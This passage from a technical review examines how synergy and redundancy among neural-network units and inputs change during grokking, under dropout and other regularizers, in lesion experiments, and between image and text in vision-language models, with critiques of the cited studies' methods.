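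The clothing model also probably did not grok in the usual sense, because it had no long period of fitting the training data without generalizing. Its training accuracy leveled off near 70%, and it classified fewer than 10% of new bags correctly. The study is a good reason not to treat the sign of the O-information as a universal marker of learning, but it provides little evidence about how synergy among hidden units changes during grokking.

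### Why joint information can come late

Parity shows why a network might learn to combine inputs only after a delay. In the earlier three-bit example, knowing only one or two of the bits gives no information about the parity. If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity is the product y = x₁x₂x₃.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change would affect the error. Take a hidden unit that adds the three bits and a constant of 2, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is active unless all three bits are −1. The signal for strengthening or weakening the first weight is the average of y × x₁ over the cases in which the unit is active, with the inactive case counted as zero:

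- If the answer were simply x₁, the signal would be 7/8, because y × x₁ is always 1 and the unit is active in seven of the eight cases.
- For parity, it is −1/8, because the positive and negative cases almost cancel out.
- If the constant were 0 instead of 2, the signal for parity would be exactly zero.

The weak signal exists only because the unit's activity already depends on several bits at once. It gets weaker if the three relevant bits are mixed with many irrelevant ones, because the unit then responds to a sum of many more bits.

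Barak and colleagues studied that harder problem in 2022 and found that networks can learn it. Accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then jumps. During the plateau, the network makes steady progress that doesn't show up in the error, as training gradually strengthens the weights from the relevant bits, which have a slightly larger signal than the others.

In 2023, Abbe and colleagues introduced leap complexity, which measures how many new inputs a network has to pick up at once while learning a function. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of three. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same three-way product but has a leap of only one, because the network can learn the first term, use it to find the second, and then find the third. Their theory describes training as a series of plateaus, with larger leaps taking longer. A joint dependence on several inputs therefore needn't cause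 a long delay if simpler terms lead up to it.

Addition is an example of learning in steps. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) examined transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as they learned to add four numbers. The highest digit of each number is correlated with the highest digit of the sum, so the networks could learn something about this relationship immediately. A lower digit of one number becomes informative about the corresponding digit of the sum only once the network has some information about the carry into the next higher place. The networks learned the digits in roughly that order, from highest to lowest. The paper measured signals in the data, so its measurements don't prove that the networks represent the carry explicitly.

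All these arguments are about synergy between inputs. They explain why a network takes a long time to learn to compute a parity or a modular sum, but not how its units will represent the answer at the end of training.

### A conjecture about grokking

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. Information available from single units gives the optimizer a strong signal from the start, so the network first learns redundant representations. Synergistic ones appear only when the optimizer finds a coordinated set of weights. They predict that the hidden layer's O-information will switch from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and that penalizing synergy during training will delay the jump. A smooth change in O-information that follows training accuracy would be evidence against their conjecture.

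They cite Clauw and colleagues as partial support. The early phases fit, because redundancy dominates first and then falls as synergy rises. The timing fits less well. At low weight decay, the first rise in synergy doesn't lead to generalization, and during the second rise, redundancy increases too. When accuracy on new equations improves, synergy is falling and redundancy is rising, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Stronger weight decay brings the synergy peak closer to the jump in accuracy, but synergy still falls afterward.

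The published curves can't settle the matter because they show the most synergistic and most redundant combinations of clusters, scaled to run from 0 to 1, while the conjecture is about the sign of the O-information for the whole layer. The proposed test also doesn't clearly classify a rise in synergy before the jump followed by a fall during it. The findings of Barak and colleagues suggest another complication, since a network that gradually strengthens the right weights could build up synergy well before its accuracy changes.

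### Other measurements made during training

One more recent study, *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), found a fall followed by a rise instead. Rajpal and Goodman fed signals from chaotic systems into a reservoir of 500 neurons with fixed connections, and trained a narrow layer behind it to help predict the next value. They tracked ψ, the measure that Tolle and colleagues used. It compares how well a summary of the network predicts its own future with the total of how well each neuron alone predicts that future. ψ fell early in training and then rose to its maximum, while the prediction error fell throughout. The networks with the narrow layer could also predict systems that weren't in their training data.

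The researchers link the later rise to grokking, but the error fell steadily, without the long plateau seen in modular addition. The reservoir's connections never changed, so its neurons responded to a given signal in the same way throughout, and training changed only how the trained layer combined their responses. Because ψ subtracts a term for each of the 500 neurons, the early dip could also come from a summary that many neurons predicted equally well.

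Rajpal and Goodman also report a higher ψ for harder tasks, which would support the first view. But they made the tasks harder by sampling the signal less often, so that each value revealed less about the next. ψ is calculated by subtracting 500 terms from a single term, and this change shrinks all of them, so ψ could rise without any additional synergy. They divided each curve by the size of its starting value, which may correct for some of this.

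Two further studies measured synergy between inputs. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) measured how much of a network's correct output one could infer from a single input, or from all the inputs but one. A network that simply repeats the first input of an XOR gate scores 0.5 bits, while one that computes XOR scores zero. In small networks learning addition, multiplication and three other functions, the value rose at first and then fell. As it fell, the networks came to depend more on the full combination of inputs. One would expect this from a network that learns the right function, and its hidden units could still use simpler codes.

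Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, associate the synergy that develops late in training with overfitting. They masked parts of an input and measured interactions, which are effects that appear only when certain parts are present together. For two patches of an image, the interaction is the network's score with both patches, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Untrained networks had many interactions among medium-sized groups of patches. Training first removed these, leaving mostly interactions among small groups, and then added interactions among larger and larger groups. This second phase began at about the time the gap between training and test error started to widen, which is a sign of overfitting.

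These interactions are effects on a score, not amounts of information, but the contrast with grokking is still useful. In modular addition, no rule that uses one number at a time can work, so a network has to combine its inputs to generalize. In image recognition, small groups of patches provide evidence that carries over to new pictures, while a large combination may only identify a particular training image. Late synergy can therefore accompany either generalization or memorization, depending on the task.

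*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that a synergistic core forms gradually during training in the language model Pythia-1B.

### Combining first and compressing later

The idea that synergy rises while a network combines inputs and falls while it compresses the result reasonably summarizes Clauw and colleagues' experiment. It also fits the peak in representational complexity that Ehrlich and colleagues found in networks that memorized random labels. But it doesn't hold for training in general, since Tax and colleagues saw pairwise synergy about the digit rise steadily, and ψ moved in the opposite order in the reservoir study.

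The two stages may also overlap. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) tracked how a network represents numbers in modular arithmetic. It found that the representation concentrated sharply into a few Fourier modes (regular waves across the range of numbers) during the emergence stage, before full generalization. By that measure, the network was already compressing while it learned to combine its inputs. A network that uses fewer waves may still need two units for each one, because a unit that follows one wave has nearly the same value at two points in each cycle. A second, shifted unit would tell those points apart, and the pair would then be synergistic.

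The choice of target matters even more. An untrained hidden layer of 250 neurons usually has a different state for every pair of numbers, so it already contains all 6.6 bits about the answer. How much of this information a single neuron provides depends on how precisely its activity is measured. An active neuron's exact value is different for practically every pair, so one neuron is enough to identify the answer in about half of all cases. If its activity is sorted into a few bins, the same neuron provides very little information, although the whole layer still distinguishes nearly all the pairs. With the answer as the target, the synergy measured at the start would therefore depend on the precision of the measurement, not on anything the network had learned. The rise that Clauw and colleagues found is instead a change in how the hidden neurons' activities relate to one another. A study of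 synergy about the answer would have to limit how much information the layer can hold, for example by using a few units with only a few possible values each, as Ehrlich and colleagues did.

Such a study could use two averages that Gutknecht and colleagues proposed, the degree of redundancy r̄ and the degree of vulnerability v̄, which don't depend on a redundancy rule. If r̄ is below one half, more than half of the information is unavailable from any single unit, as long as no term in the decomposition is negative. The researchers would save the network at many points in training and calculate both averages for the correct answer, using equations outside the training set and subtracting the values for shuffled answers. If the network combines first and compresses later, r̄ should fall before the jump in accuracy and rise afterward, while v̄ should rise and then fall. Testing networks with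 slightly too little data to grok would show whether this pattern accompanies generalization or just long training.

A simpler experiment would take the networks of Proca and colleagues and keep training them, using weight decay, long after they had mastered both tasks. If synergy fell while accuracy stayed the same, the higher synergy at the end of the original experiments would have been a temporary stage in learning. If synergy stayed high, compression alone wouldn't reconcile the two views.

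## What dropout and other regularizers do to synergy, redundancy and robustness

How a network distributes its information depends on the training method as well as the task. Regularizers are training techniques that keep a network from fitting its examples too closely. One is weight decay, which changed how synergy developed in the grokking experiments. Dropout affects how units rely on each other more directly, because it disables some of them during training.

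Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, and Srivastava and colleagues developed it in a longer paper in 2014. For each training example, every unit in the chosen layers has a fixed probability of outputting zero, so the set of silenced units varies randomly between examples. After training, all the units stay on. Dropout was originally meant to prevent "co-adaptation", in which a unit becomes useful only in combination with several particular others. Such units carry synergistic information, so one would expect dropout to reduce synergy.

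### How much information survives

Suppose a layer of three units carries one bit about the answer, and each unit drops out independently 50% of the time. If each unit holds a copy of the bit, the layer loses it only when all three drop out, so the bit survives 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. If the bit is instead the parity of the three units, it survives only when all three stay on, which happens 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time.

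| How the layer holds the bit | Units | Survival at 10% dropout | Survival at 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one unit | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Copies in three units | 3 | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| XOR of two units | 2 | 81% | 25% |
| Parity of three units | 3 | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| Readable from any two of three units | 3 | 97.2% | 50% |
| XOR in each of four separate pairs | 8 | 99.9% | 68.4% |
| Copies in eight units | 8 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

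Joint codes look fragile in this table only when the layer holds a single copy of them. In the code with four pairs, each pair stays intact a quarter of the time and any intact pair is enough to recover the bit, so the bit survives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of the time. It survives more often than a bit stored in a single dedicated unit, even though no unit in the code carries any information alone. Storing a copy of the bit in each of the eight units would be more robust still.

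A code that lets any two of three units reveal a bit is also synergistic and fairly robust. It needs units with three possible values. If b is the bit and r is chosen at random from 0, 1 and 2, the units can hold r, r + b and r + 2b, with each sum wrapping around after 2. Gutknecht and colleagues use this kind of code to distinguish two meanings of redundancy. Information can be redundant because several units each provide it, or because it survives the loss of any one unit. This code is redundant only in the second sense, since no single unit provides any information about the bit. The two meanings coincide when there are only two sources, so pairwise studies can't distinguish them.

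Joint codes can protect information better than copies do. The Hamming code, a standard error-correcting code, stores four bits in four units and adds three units that each hold the parity of a different trio of those bits. At 10% dropout, each of the four bits can be recovered 99.7% of the time. Copying does worse with seven units because it can back up only three of the bits, and the fourth can be recovered only 90% of the time. At 50% dropout the Hamming code loses its advantage. Each of its bits can be recovered 68% of the time, compared with 75% for a copied bit and 50% for a bit without a copy.

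Gutknecht and colleagues analyzed the same code with bits that flip at random instead of vanishing. A little noise lowered the degree of redundancy r̄ for one message bit to below 1, which means some of the information about that bit was synergistic. That information came from the parity checks, which correct some of the errors.

These figures measure only whether the information is still in the layer, but later layers must also be able to use it. A dropped unit outputs zero, which in many networks is also the normal output of an inactive unit, so a broken XOR pair can produce a wrong answer when it should produce none. Gradient descent also learns parities slowly, so a network trained with dropout is more likely to learn redundant copies than an error-correcting code.

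Pairwise measurements can fail to show whether a layer holds a joint code once or repeats it. Take a layer of eight units in which one pair holds a bit as an XOR and the other six units are idle. Each unit in the pair has synergy with one of its seven partners, so its average pairwise synergy is a seventh of a bit. Every unit in the code with four pairs, which repeats the bit, has the same average. But losing one unit of the single pair destroys the information, while losing any one unit of the four pairs does no harm. The degree of vulnerability v̄ differs between the two codes, at 2 for the single pair and 0 for the four pairs.

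### Noise in systems that don't learn

Orio, Mediano and Rosas (2023), in *Dynamical noise can enhance high-order statistical structure in complex systems*, challenge the idea that synergy breaks easily. They simulated elementary cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells where one fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbors. They joined 17 cells into a ring, ran each rule for 800 steps, and made cells deviate from the rule with a set probability. They then measured the O-information of the resulting patterns and the total strength of the dependencies among the cells.

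Under some rules, moderate noise strengthened the dependencies, but any new structure that noise created was redundant. One rule switched from mostly redundant to mostly synergistic patterns as noise increased. The total strength of its dependencies didn't rise, so Orio and colleagues think the noise destroyed redundancy rather than creating synergy. Rules built from more XOR operations were affected by lower levels of noise.

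The study therefore shows that dependencies among many parts can withstand noise or even benefit from it, but gives little reason to think that synergy can. The automata also can't adapt, whereas dropout matters in a neural network because training can produce a different code.

### Dropout in networks that learn logic gates

Proca and colleagues tested this in networks with two layers of ten neurons. Some learned COPY, in which the output repeats the first of two input bits, and others learned XOR, which requires both bits. The researchers used dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with ten networks for each setting. They calculated redundancy and synergy with dropout turned off.

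As dropout increased, both the redundancy and the synergy of the two inputs fell in the COPY networks but not in the XOR networks. Proca and colleagues conclude that dropout encourages networks to discard irrelevant input.

The MMI rule explains why redundancy and synergy fell together. A first layer that keeps the two input bits separate is the two-bit copy discussed earlier, whose information MMI splits evenly between redundancy and synergy. A layer that keeps only the first bit gets zero for both. The result is therefore good evidence that the networks stopped carrying the second bit, but it doesn't show that they had been combining the two bits before.

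Dropout raised redundancy among the hidden neurons for both gates. This would be expected if networks protect important information by duplicating it, but in the COPY networks the increase could also come from discarding the second input. Once a layer carries only the first bit, each of its neurons either follows that bit or never changes, so any two informative neurons are redundant. The XOR result is better evidence of duplication because those networks still needed both inputs. However, duplication is easy in this setting, since ten neurons have only four input combinations to represent.

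These figures are shares of the total information, so we can't tell from the rise in redundancy alone whether the unique share, the synergistic share or both fell. Proca and colleagues interpret dropout as reducing both.

### Removing neurons after training

The researchers then lesioned the trained networks. They scored each neuron by its average pairwise synergy with the other neurons in its layer. In each layer, they switched neurons off one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic, and measured accuracy as they went. Unlike dropout, a lesion is permanent, and the network's weights are not adjusted afterward.

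Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage than removing the least synergistic ones, especially in XOR networks. Dropout made the networks more robust overall. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed. XOR networks trained with dropout could lose more of their least synergistic neurons than those trained without it, but their accuracy still fell quickly when the most synergistic neurons were removed first. The pattern was the same with twenty neurons per layer.

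Proca and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true at once:

- Synergistic neurons may hold more information collectively than other neurons hold individually.
- The task may need their information because it requires combining sources.
- Their information may be easier to damage, since removing one neuron affects everything it holds jointly with others.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a lesion removes information, interrupts the combining of inputs, and disables the lost neuron's partners at once. Comparing the gates doesn't help much either, because an XOR network has to integrate its inputs and carry two input bits, while a COPY network only has to carry one. A useful control would be a network that outputs both input bits separately, since it would have to carry as much input information as an XOR network without combining any of it. If lesions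 hurt this network just as badly, integration wouldn't be needed to explain the damage.

Part of the result is also unsurprising given how MMI works. A neuron whose output never changes has no synergy with any other neuron, and two identical neurons have no synergy with each other. Neurons with low scores are therefore often silent or replaceable, and removing them should do little harm whatever role synergy plays.

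Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, raise a different problem with lesions. Switching neurons off gives later layers activity patterns that they did not receive in training. Accuracy might drop because the missing neurons were important, or only because the remaining ones are receiving unfamiliar input. This affects the comparison between networks with and without dropout, because dropout trains a network with neurons missing. Some of that network's robustness to lesions could come from later layers having learned to handle zeroed inputs, with no change in how much information the neurons duplicate.

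To avoid the problem, Clauw and colleagues retrained parts of networks. They used 20 digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each and no regularization. In each layer, they searched for the group of neurons that was most synergistic together with the label, reset those neurons to their initial weights, and retrained them with the rest of the network frozen. These subnetworks lost less accuracy than groups chosen at random or by how much each neuron alone revealed about the label. The two methods based on single neurons did no better than chance. This suggests that a synergy score captures more than how informative each neuron is. But the result doesn't show what the finished network depends on, and the same is true of the retrained subnetworks in the grokking experiments.

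### More robustness with few extra copies

Gutknecht and colleagues also used the degrees of redundancy and vulnerability to test dropout. They trained new digit classifiers of the same design as before, applying a mild form of dropout to one of the three five-neuron layers. For every training example, exactly one randomly chosen neuron in that layer output zero. They trained ten networks for each layer.

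Dropout cut the layer's vulnerability by a factor of about a hundred and left the network's accuracy nearly unchanged. After training with dropout, switching off one neuron in that layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in standard networks, depending on the layer.

The degree of redundancy changed much less. It rose moderately when dropout acted on the first of the three layers, with no comparable rise in the other two. So the networks became far more robust without making the label available from many more single neurons. This could happen if one neuron holds a piece of information and several others together provide a backup. Then r is 1, as it would be without the backup, but v drops from 1 to 0. Dropout may therefore not simply trade synergy for redundancy, since the backup could itself be synergistic.

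The training and the lesions both removed one neuron at a time, so the result doesn't show how these networks would cope with losing two or three. The concern about familiar damage applies here too, but not to vulnerability, which depends only on the information in the layer and not on how later layers use it.

Gutknecht and colleagues also point out, in relation to the logic-gate lesions, that a neuron can have high pairwise synergy even when the rest of the layer fully preserves its information. Calculating each neuron's vulnerability in the XOR networks would show whether the neurons that caused damage when lesioned were the ones whose information was unavailable from the rest of the layer.

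### Which kind of synergy dropout suppresses

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, explain more precisely what dropout discourages. They study interactions, effects on a network's output that a group of variables produces together and that no smaller group can account for. With a dropout rate of p, all k variables in a group stay on with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. They prove that dropout scales the training signal for a k-way interaction by this factor. At a rate of 50%, the effect of a single variable keeps half its signal, while a four-way interaction keeps a sixteenth.

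Dropout offsets the large number of possible interactions. With 25 inputs, there are 300 pairs, 2,300 groups of three and 12,650 groups of four, and some will seem to predict the answer by chance. In networks trained on pure noise, dropout reduced the learned effects, with the largest reduction in the high-order ones.

Dropout should therefore do harm when a task has real interactions. The researchers tested this by adding random numbers to newsgroup posts that a network had to sort into 20 categories. A post belonged to a 21st category if all the added numbers were above 0.5. The best dropout rate was 0.375 with one added number, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. This trend fits the theory, but the 21st category also shrank from half of all posts to an eighth as numbers were added, which may have affected the best rate. The best rate was zero for predicting demand for New York's shared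 bicycles, where the time of day and the day of the week interact.

Interactions and PID synergy overlap but aren't the same. XOR is a pure interaction, but a plain sum has synergy under MMI without having any interactions, as in the earlier example of a unit that adds two Gaussian sources. Dropout should therefore suppress XOR-like synergy much more than the synergy that comes from adding signals. This matters for the NeuroGym results because the Gaussian copula detects additive synergy but misses XOR. Proca and colleagues used dropout only on the logic gates, so it remains untested whether dropout would reduce the synergy they measured in networks that learn two tasks.

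### Other regularizers

Lengerich and colleagues also tested weight decay and early stopping, and didn't find the same effect in either. Weight decay reduced high-order interactions only modestly. Making it strong enough to match dropout destabilized training, and above a strength of 0.2 the networks gave the same output for every input. Early stopping, which ends training before the network starts to overfit, doesn't specifically target interactions. It works well with dropout, though, because dropout delays the learning of interactions and early stopping then stops it.

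Data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, might even favor synergy. Westphal and colleagues trained image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers on randomly cropped and flipped photographs. They estimated the share of information in a network's predictions that depended on the particular crop or flip once the original image was known. They call this synergy between the image and the noise. Networks with more of this synergy had a smaller gap between training and test performance (correlation −0.79).

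This result is hard to interpret. A classifier whose predictions didn't depend on the crop would score zero, although ignoring irrelevant changes is usually a sign of good generalization. The researchers also estimated the score by training a second network to imitate the first from unaltered images, so poor imitation raises the score. The networks also differed in depth, which could affect both the score and the gap. Finally, the sources are an image and a random change to it, so the study doesn't show how regularization affects synergy among units.

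Adversarial training has no single effect. It trains a network on inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to mislead it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how it changes the number of features a layer represents. A network can represent more features than it has units by spreading them over overlapping groups of units, an arrangement called superposition. To count the features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then calculated

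F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total feature activity. If ten features are equally active, F is 10. If one of them dominates, F is close to 1.

Adversarial training as much as doubled F when the networks had to distinguish two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% when they had to distinguish ten. The effect also depended on capacity, since single-layer networks with 8 units lost features while those with 512 gained them. Robustness can therefore come with either more features or fewer. F doesn't measure synergy, but these results are a reason not to assume that every method that makes networks more robust also makes their codes simpler.

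### Width, clusters and large models

The effect of dropout also depends on the size of the network. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on tasks that each required computing the parity of four bits, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. Dropout reduced F by up to half, most sharply in the narrow networks. They suggest that each feature takes up more units when it has to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. But accuracy also fell, so some of the missing features may be parities that the networks never learned.

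Larger networks provide less direct evidence about synergy. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that dropout made image classifiers easier to divide into clusters of neurons with relatively weak connections between them. It describes this as the opposite of what one might expect, because dropout encourages each neuron to draw on many others. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that such divisions can reveal groups of neurons that matter for performance and respond to related features of the input. But clusters alone don't show how dropout affects synergy, because a network could use separate clusters to store several copies of the same information or to repeat a joint code.

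Widening a network can produce redundancy even without dropout. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) examines image classifiers of increasing width trained on CIFAR10. Beyond a critical width, extra neurons in the last hidden layer mostly duplicate existing ones, and accuracy improves because the network averages over more of them. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) describes a similar finding by Nanda and colleagues, who kept only a random sample of the neurons in pretrained networks and found that accuracy on other tasks hardly fell.

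Random sampling can show that information is robust, but it can't rule out synergy. Suppose a layer of 2,000 units stores the same bit as an XOR in each of 1,000 separate pairs of units. If a random 10% of the units remain, each pair has about a 1% chance of being intact, but the chance that at least one pair survives is above 99.99%. A purely synergistic code can therefore withstand heavy damage if the layer is wide enough, the network repeats the code often enough, and it can still decode the surviving copies.

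Developers of large language models often don't use dropout in the main training run. Google trained PaLM this way in 2022, but the companies behind today's leading models publish few such details. Dropout is less useful when data is plentiful, and Lengerich and colleagues recommend lower rates or none for large datasets. In models trained without it, the balance between synergy and redundancy must depend on other influences, such as the training data, the architecture and the number of units.

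## Does multimodal training raise synergy in large vision-language models?

The "modalities" in the NeuroGym experiment were only blocks of numbers. Large vision-language models answer questions about real photographs, and some newer models also accept sound and video. These models are an obvious place to test whether learning to handle several modalities raises synergy.

Several research groups have studied this, but they measured synergy between modalities, with the image and the text as sources and the model's answer as the target. Synergy among units is a different quantity, and either can rise without the other. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a car, which is equally likely to be red or blue, and one of two questions: "Is the car red?" or "Is the car blue?" A model that always answers "yes" has no synergy between the modalities. If it learns to answer correctly, this synergy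 rises to 1 bit, because the image and the question together determine the answer, while neither alone gives any information about it. But the last hidden layer may hold the answer in a single unit, in which case synergy among its units about the answer is still zero. Further training might replace that unit with two units that match for "yes" and differ for "no". Synergy among units would then rise to 1 bit, while the answers and the synergy between the modalities stayed the same.

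Because the target is the model's own answer, high synergy doesn't mean the answer is right. A model that answered every question about the car wrongly would also have 1 bit of synergy.

### Estimating synergy for images and sentences

An image and a sentence reach a language model as thousands of numbers, far too many to sort into bins. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, developed an estimator called BATCH for inputs of this size. It applies the BROJA rule and uses neural networks to search for the least informative joint distribution:

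1. Take a batch of examples, often 256, each with an image vector, a text vector and a probability for every possible answer.
2. Use two small networks to score every combination of image, text and answer in the batch, including images and texts that never appeared together. The scores represent an invented joint distribution.
3. Rescale the scores repeatedly until each image and each text has the same relationship with the answers as in the real data.
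4. Calculate how much the invented pairs reveal about the answer, and adjust the two networks to reduce that amount. Repeat with new batches.
5. Subtract the lowest amount from the information in the real pairs. The difference is the synergy.

In the car example, neither source alone gives any information about the answer, so the invented distribution can make the answer a coin toss. The lowest amount of information is therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

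The method requires a finite list of possible answers, so it suits multiple-choice questions but not free conversation. It also needs good estimates of what each source alone implies about the answer, and batches large enough to represent the whole dataset. If the search in step 4 doesn't reach the true minimum, the synergy estimate is too low.

BATCH gave exact results for AND, OR and XOR. It did worse on artificial data with 50-dimensional hidden causes. When the label depended only on the combination of the two sources, the true synergy was about 0.56 bits, but BATCH found 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 bits of redundancy, though there was no redundancy. When the label depended only on shared information, BATCH found about half the true amount but correctly classified nearly all of what it found. A low synergy estimate from BATCH may therefore be partly due to estimation error.

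Liang and colleagues also decomposed the information that the inputs in some datasets carry about the right answer, using an exact method that first sorts the inputs into clusters. Synergy made up 75% of the total in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, and 83% in CLEVR, which uses computer-generated scenes. VQA 2.0 pairs the same question with different images by design. Tasks like these call for combining the modalities, but a model may not combine them.

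### Image and text in multiple-choice questions

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied BATCH to 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMBench (general visual reasoning), POPE (whether an object is in the picture), Reefknot (how objects relate to each other) and PMC-VQA (medical images). The two sources were the average of the image's vectors and that of the text's vectors. To get a model's answer from the text alone, they replaced the image's vectors with random noise of the same average and spread. They replaced the text's vectors in the same way to get its answer from the image alone.

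Almost all the information was either synergistic or unique to the text. On MMBench and POPE, synergy played the larger role, and models with more of it tended to be more accurate (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74). On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, text-only information played the larger role, and the correlation between synergy and accuracy was weaker (0.36 and 0.43).

The question format explains part of this. If noise replaces the text, the model has neither the question nor the list of options, so it has little basis for choosing one. In a Reefknot example that Xiu and colleagues print, all four models gave each option a 25% chance when they had only the image. If the image alone carries no information about the answer, redundancy and image-only information must both be zero, and the three PID equations leave

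S = I(image; answer | text)

under every redundancy rule. In other words, synergy is whatever the image adds once the model has the text. That is a reasonable measure of whether a model uses the image, but it doesn't distinguish difficult visual reasoning from reading a number off a sign.

As their main behavioral check, Xiu and colleagues removed the images and found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This check is less independent than it looks. The synergy estimate already depends on how answers change when noise replaces the image, so we should expect a strong correlation. The result still shows that the estimates reflect something about behavior.

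Synergy differs greatly between model families. On MMBench, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 1.11 bits of synergy and Google's Gemma3-4B had 0.17. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same values in a study that included 20 vision-language models. Removing the images lowered Qwen's accuracy from 85.4% to 74.2%, but Gemma's only from 78.8% to 77.5%. So even on a benchmark where synergy is prominent, the models could answer most questions from the text alone.

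A yes-or-no answer on POPE can't carry more than 1 bit of information, but the four parts that Fang and colleagues report add up to 1.26 bits for LLaVA-OneVision-72B and 1.38 bits for Gemma3-12B. Differences of a few tenths of a bit between models therefore mean little, though the gap between the Qwen and Gemma models on MMBench is much larger.

### Model size and training stage

Bigger models tend to have more synergy between modalities. Xiu and colleagues compared small, medium and very large versions of five families on MMBench and POPE. Synergy's share rose in nine of the ten steps up in size, by 0.4 to 36.8 percentage points. It fell by 6.3 points between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, although accuracy improved slightly.

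The amount of synergy can also grow while its share stays about the same. In Fang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-VL on MMBench, synergy grew from 0.72 to 1.22 bits between the 2- and 32-billion-parameter versions, but its share stayed close to 60% because text-only information grew too. In Gemma 3, synergy stayed below 0.2 bits from 4 to 27 billion parameters. A model's family, which reflects its training data and design, evidently matters more to synergy than its size.

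Only one of these experiments tracked synergy during multimodal training. Xiu and colleagues retrained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open research model that joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model. The first of its two training stages adjusts only the projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The second, visual instruction tuning, trains the projector and the language model together on questions and instructions about images. They saved each model four times per stage and tested it on MMBench and PMC-VQA.

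Synergy and text-only information both stayed close to zero throughout the first stage and rose during the second. By the end, synergy was the largest part in the 7-billion-parameter model, but text-only information was by far the largest in the 13-billion-parameter one.

Synergy between modalities did grow, but learning to combine them may not be the only cause. Text-only information was also near zero at first, which is odd because the language model had already learned from a great deal of text. The answer format may be one reason. When a model gives the listed options too little total probability, Xiu and colleagues treat its answer as a uniform guess, which carries no information of any kind. Some of the later rise in synergy could therefore come from learning to reply with one of the options.

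### Following the information through the layers

Another study of LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to contradict this result. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) found little synergy in that model or in LLaVA-1.6-7B. Wu, Zhang and Zhou used six types of questions about photographs, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. At each of the 32 layers, they separately averaged the vectors at the image's positions and those at the question's positions, and treated the two averages as sources. They then reduced the number of dimensions and used an invertible neural network to reshape the data into bell curves, so that they could estimate synergy with Gaussian formulas.

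In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the question's positions uniquely held 18.05 of 22.28 bits on average. Synergy was 1.28 bits, or about 6% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives a figure below 2%. Information unique to the image's positions was highest in the first layers and then declined, while that unique to the question's positions rose sharply from about layer 19.

The disagreement with Xiu and colleagues more likely comes from the choice of sources than from the redundancy rule. Wu and colleagues call their rule I_min, but the formula they give is MMI, which never yields less synergy than BROJA, so the rule can't explain the disagreement. Xiu and colleagues used the image and text as they enter the language model, whereas Wu and colleagues used the states of later layers, where the question's positions may already contain information from the image. In the car example,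 those positions could hold the answer "yes" by themselves. The answer would still depend on both inputs, but the decomposition would count it as unique information from the question's positions. This resembles the drop in representational complexity from layer to layer that Ehrlich and colleagues found in image classifiers.

Wu and colleagues tested this idea by preventing the question's positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B from drawing on the image's positions at any layer. They predicted that image-only information, synergy and total information would all rise, because visual information would stay at the image's positions. All three rose in only two of the six tasks. In the spatial relations task, for example, synergy rose from 0.85 to 1.07 bits.

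The result for the question's positions is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If these positions had gotten most of their information from the image, cutting them off from it should have removed that information. Instead, the change in their unique information ranged from a 3.3% decrease to a 9.5% increase. Wu and colleagues interpret the increases as compensation. But the target is the score that the model gives to the correct answer, and the wording of a question may predict that score well without the image.

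The totals are also implausible. They exceed 22 bits, enough to distinguish about five million equally likely values, but were estimated from samples of roughly a thousand examples. Wu and colleagues advise caution about absolute values and rely on the trends across layers. Those trends were very similar in the two models, but the models belong to the same family, and a shared bias in the method would also produce similar trends.

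Xiu and colleagues found that synergy jumped in the final layer of most models they examined. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to each layer to read out a provisional answer. The logit lens gave no meaningful answers in the middle layers of two of the models, so the late jump may partly reflect when the answer becomes readable rather than when the model combines the modalities.

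### Adding sound

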